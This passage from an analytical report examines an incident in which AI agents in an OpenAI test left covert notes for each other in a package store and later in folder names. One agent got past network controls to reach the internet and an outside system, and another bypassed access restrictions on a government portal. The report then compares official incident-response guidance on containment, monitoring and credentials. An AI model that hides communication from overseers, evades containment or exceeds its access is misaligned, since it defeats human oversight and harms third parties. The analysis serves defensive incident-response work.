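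A better question would be where an agent can write something that it or another agent can later read. In this test, those places included the package store, which the agents needed only to install software. Most companies would have a long list, since agents can leave notes in file names, calendar entries and error logs. But the list would show a team where it needs isolation, and the team could draw it up without guessing how agents will behave.

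Deleting the stored messages did not stop agents from leaving new ones. An agent left the first note on 12 May, during an earlier training run, asking others for a missing file. OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July after the agents' activity made it fail, and the later rebuild erased the message board. By 8 July agents had created a new board by writing messages in folder names. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed. It may therefore have carried the habit forward in its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, which do not change when an agent's memory or the files around it are cleared.

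A continuity check would also have worked poorly, because legitimate use of the package store changed its contents and OpenAI had no approved version of a message board to compare them with. Provenance would have been more useful, but OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the store, a practice the Five Eyes agencies warn against. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, after the first board had been in use for almost two months.

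Some of the harm could be recognised without knowing what the agent had done before. An agent that reaches the open internet from an isolated test, for example, has broken a fixed rule. OpenAI had such a rule, and its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt, but the agent then got around them through the package store. In the technical report, OpenAI claims that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, because several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, about its own tools.

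OpenAI's staff also had pieces of the history and didn't connect them. An internal team saw activity on the message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not realize how significant the communication between agents was, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports this as a failure to act on several warnings. The catalogues recommend extensive logging, but more logs would have helped little here unless someone was assigned to compare each alert with the previous one.

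The most relevant advice in the Five Eyes guidance is also its most general. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, highlights the passage in which the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to value containment and reversibility above efficiency. The agencies published the guidance on 1 May, eleven days before the first note. This advice applies to the incident however the threat is classified.

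### Ten practices for when an agent gets out

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance isn't limited to systems that outperform people at everything.

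The Five Eyes guidance and Singapore's framework both came out before it, although the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce agents' risks. It covers what to do after an agent has escaped its limits in much more detail than either of them.

| Stage | Practices | Advice on stored state, credentials or other agents |
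|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Give agents only the access they need; use single-use infrastructure where possible; limit agents to intended communication channels; restrict ways for them to persist |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure monitors | Watch agents' actions, reasoning and outputs; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
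| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Keep tamper-resistant logs; investigate and pause similar agents; revoke credentials; close hidden channels |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies of the model, software and tool settings |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Share timelines and transcripts with those affected |

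The advice on other agents fits the July incident closely. Under practice 1, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to map and restrict unauthorised communication across internal and external systems, which comes close to asking them to find where agents can leave notes. The agencies also advise operators to check after an incident whether similar agents took part, whereas OWASP's Playbook 6 covers only isolating the rogue agent with its memory and messages. The practices also call for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. This is more specific than OWASP's advice on consensus, which doesn't cover models that share the same errors.

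The guidance covers credentials both before an incident, through least privilege, and after it, through revocation, but it gives memory less attention. None of the ten practices is named for memory, and the National Law Review lists model weights, software, container images and tool configurations among the baselines to restore, but not memory. An operator could rebuild everything on that list and then reconnect an agent to a memory store that still holds notes from the incident. Single-use infrastructure would prevent this in a test, where the operator can discard the whole environment, but it is less practical for an assistant whose users expect it to remember them.

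Practice 7 also asks operators to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. This is a good test for a single agent. But a replay of one agent's run from July would show a request for help and some odd file names, and might not show that hundreds of other agents were reading them. To test controls against that incident, the operator would have to replay many runs together, in the right order.

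The practices define an incident in a way that limits how far they apply to the other risks compared here. NIST, NSA and CISA use "SI control incident" for significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. They count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat an injection as the primary cause of such an incident. The practices therefore concentrate on uninstructed actions, which OWASP's entries handle worst, and leave out actions caused by prompt injection, which those entries handle best. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST planned separate work on attacks against AI systems, which may eventually cover the response to a poisoned memory.

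An operator may not know which kind of incident it has until the investigation is over. If an agent makes a strange payment, the cause could be a planted memory or the agent's own bad plan, and in both cases someone has to revoke the credentials first. The agent that received the "GO" message is hard to classify even with all the facts, because the definition is unclear on whether another agent that has exceeded its own limits counts as an adversarial source.

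### What about the victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in what victims do next, but the July incident gives his argument some support.

Under Practice 8, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But victims then depend on the operator for this information, and the operator may be slow to find out what its agent did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to it until 20 July. For at least four days, Hugging Face had to respond without knowing who the intruder was. It couldn't pause the agents or read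 their messages, two of the most useful steps in the practices.

The delay can be much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching public spending on medicines, bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files on 18 June. The affected agency, Services Australia, received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure in Manifold's ledger was 70 days. By then, a victim that deletes its logs after 30 days would have no record of that first action to examine. The October practices are voluntary, so they give the victim no right to earlier notice.

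*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has since issued advice for defenders in response to growing AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure. Faster containment would help an organisation like Hugging Face that notices an intruder, but it would help Services Australia less if nobody there knew about the June access until the notice arrived in September.
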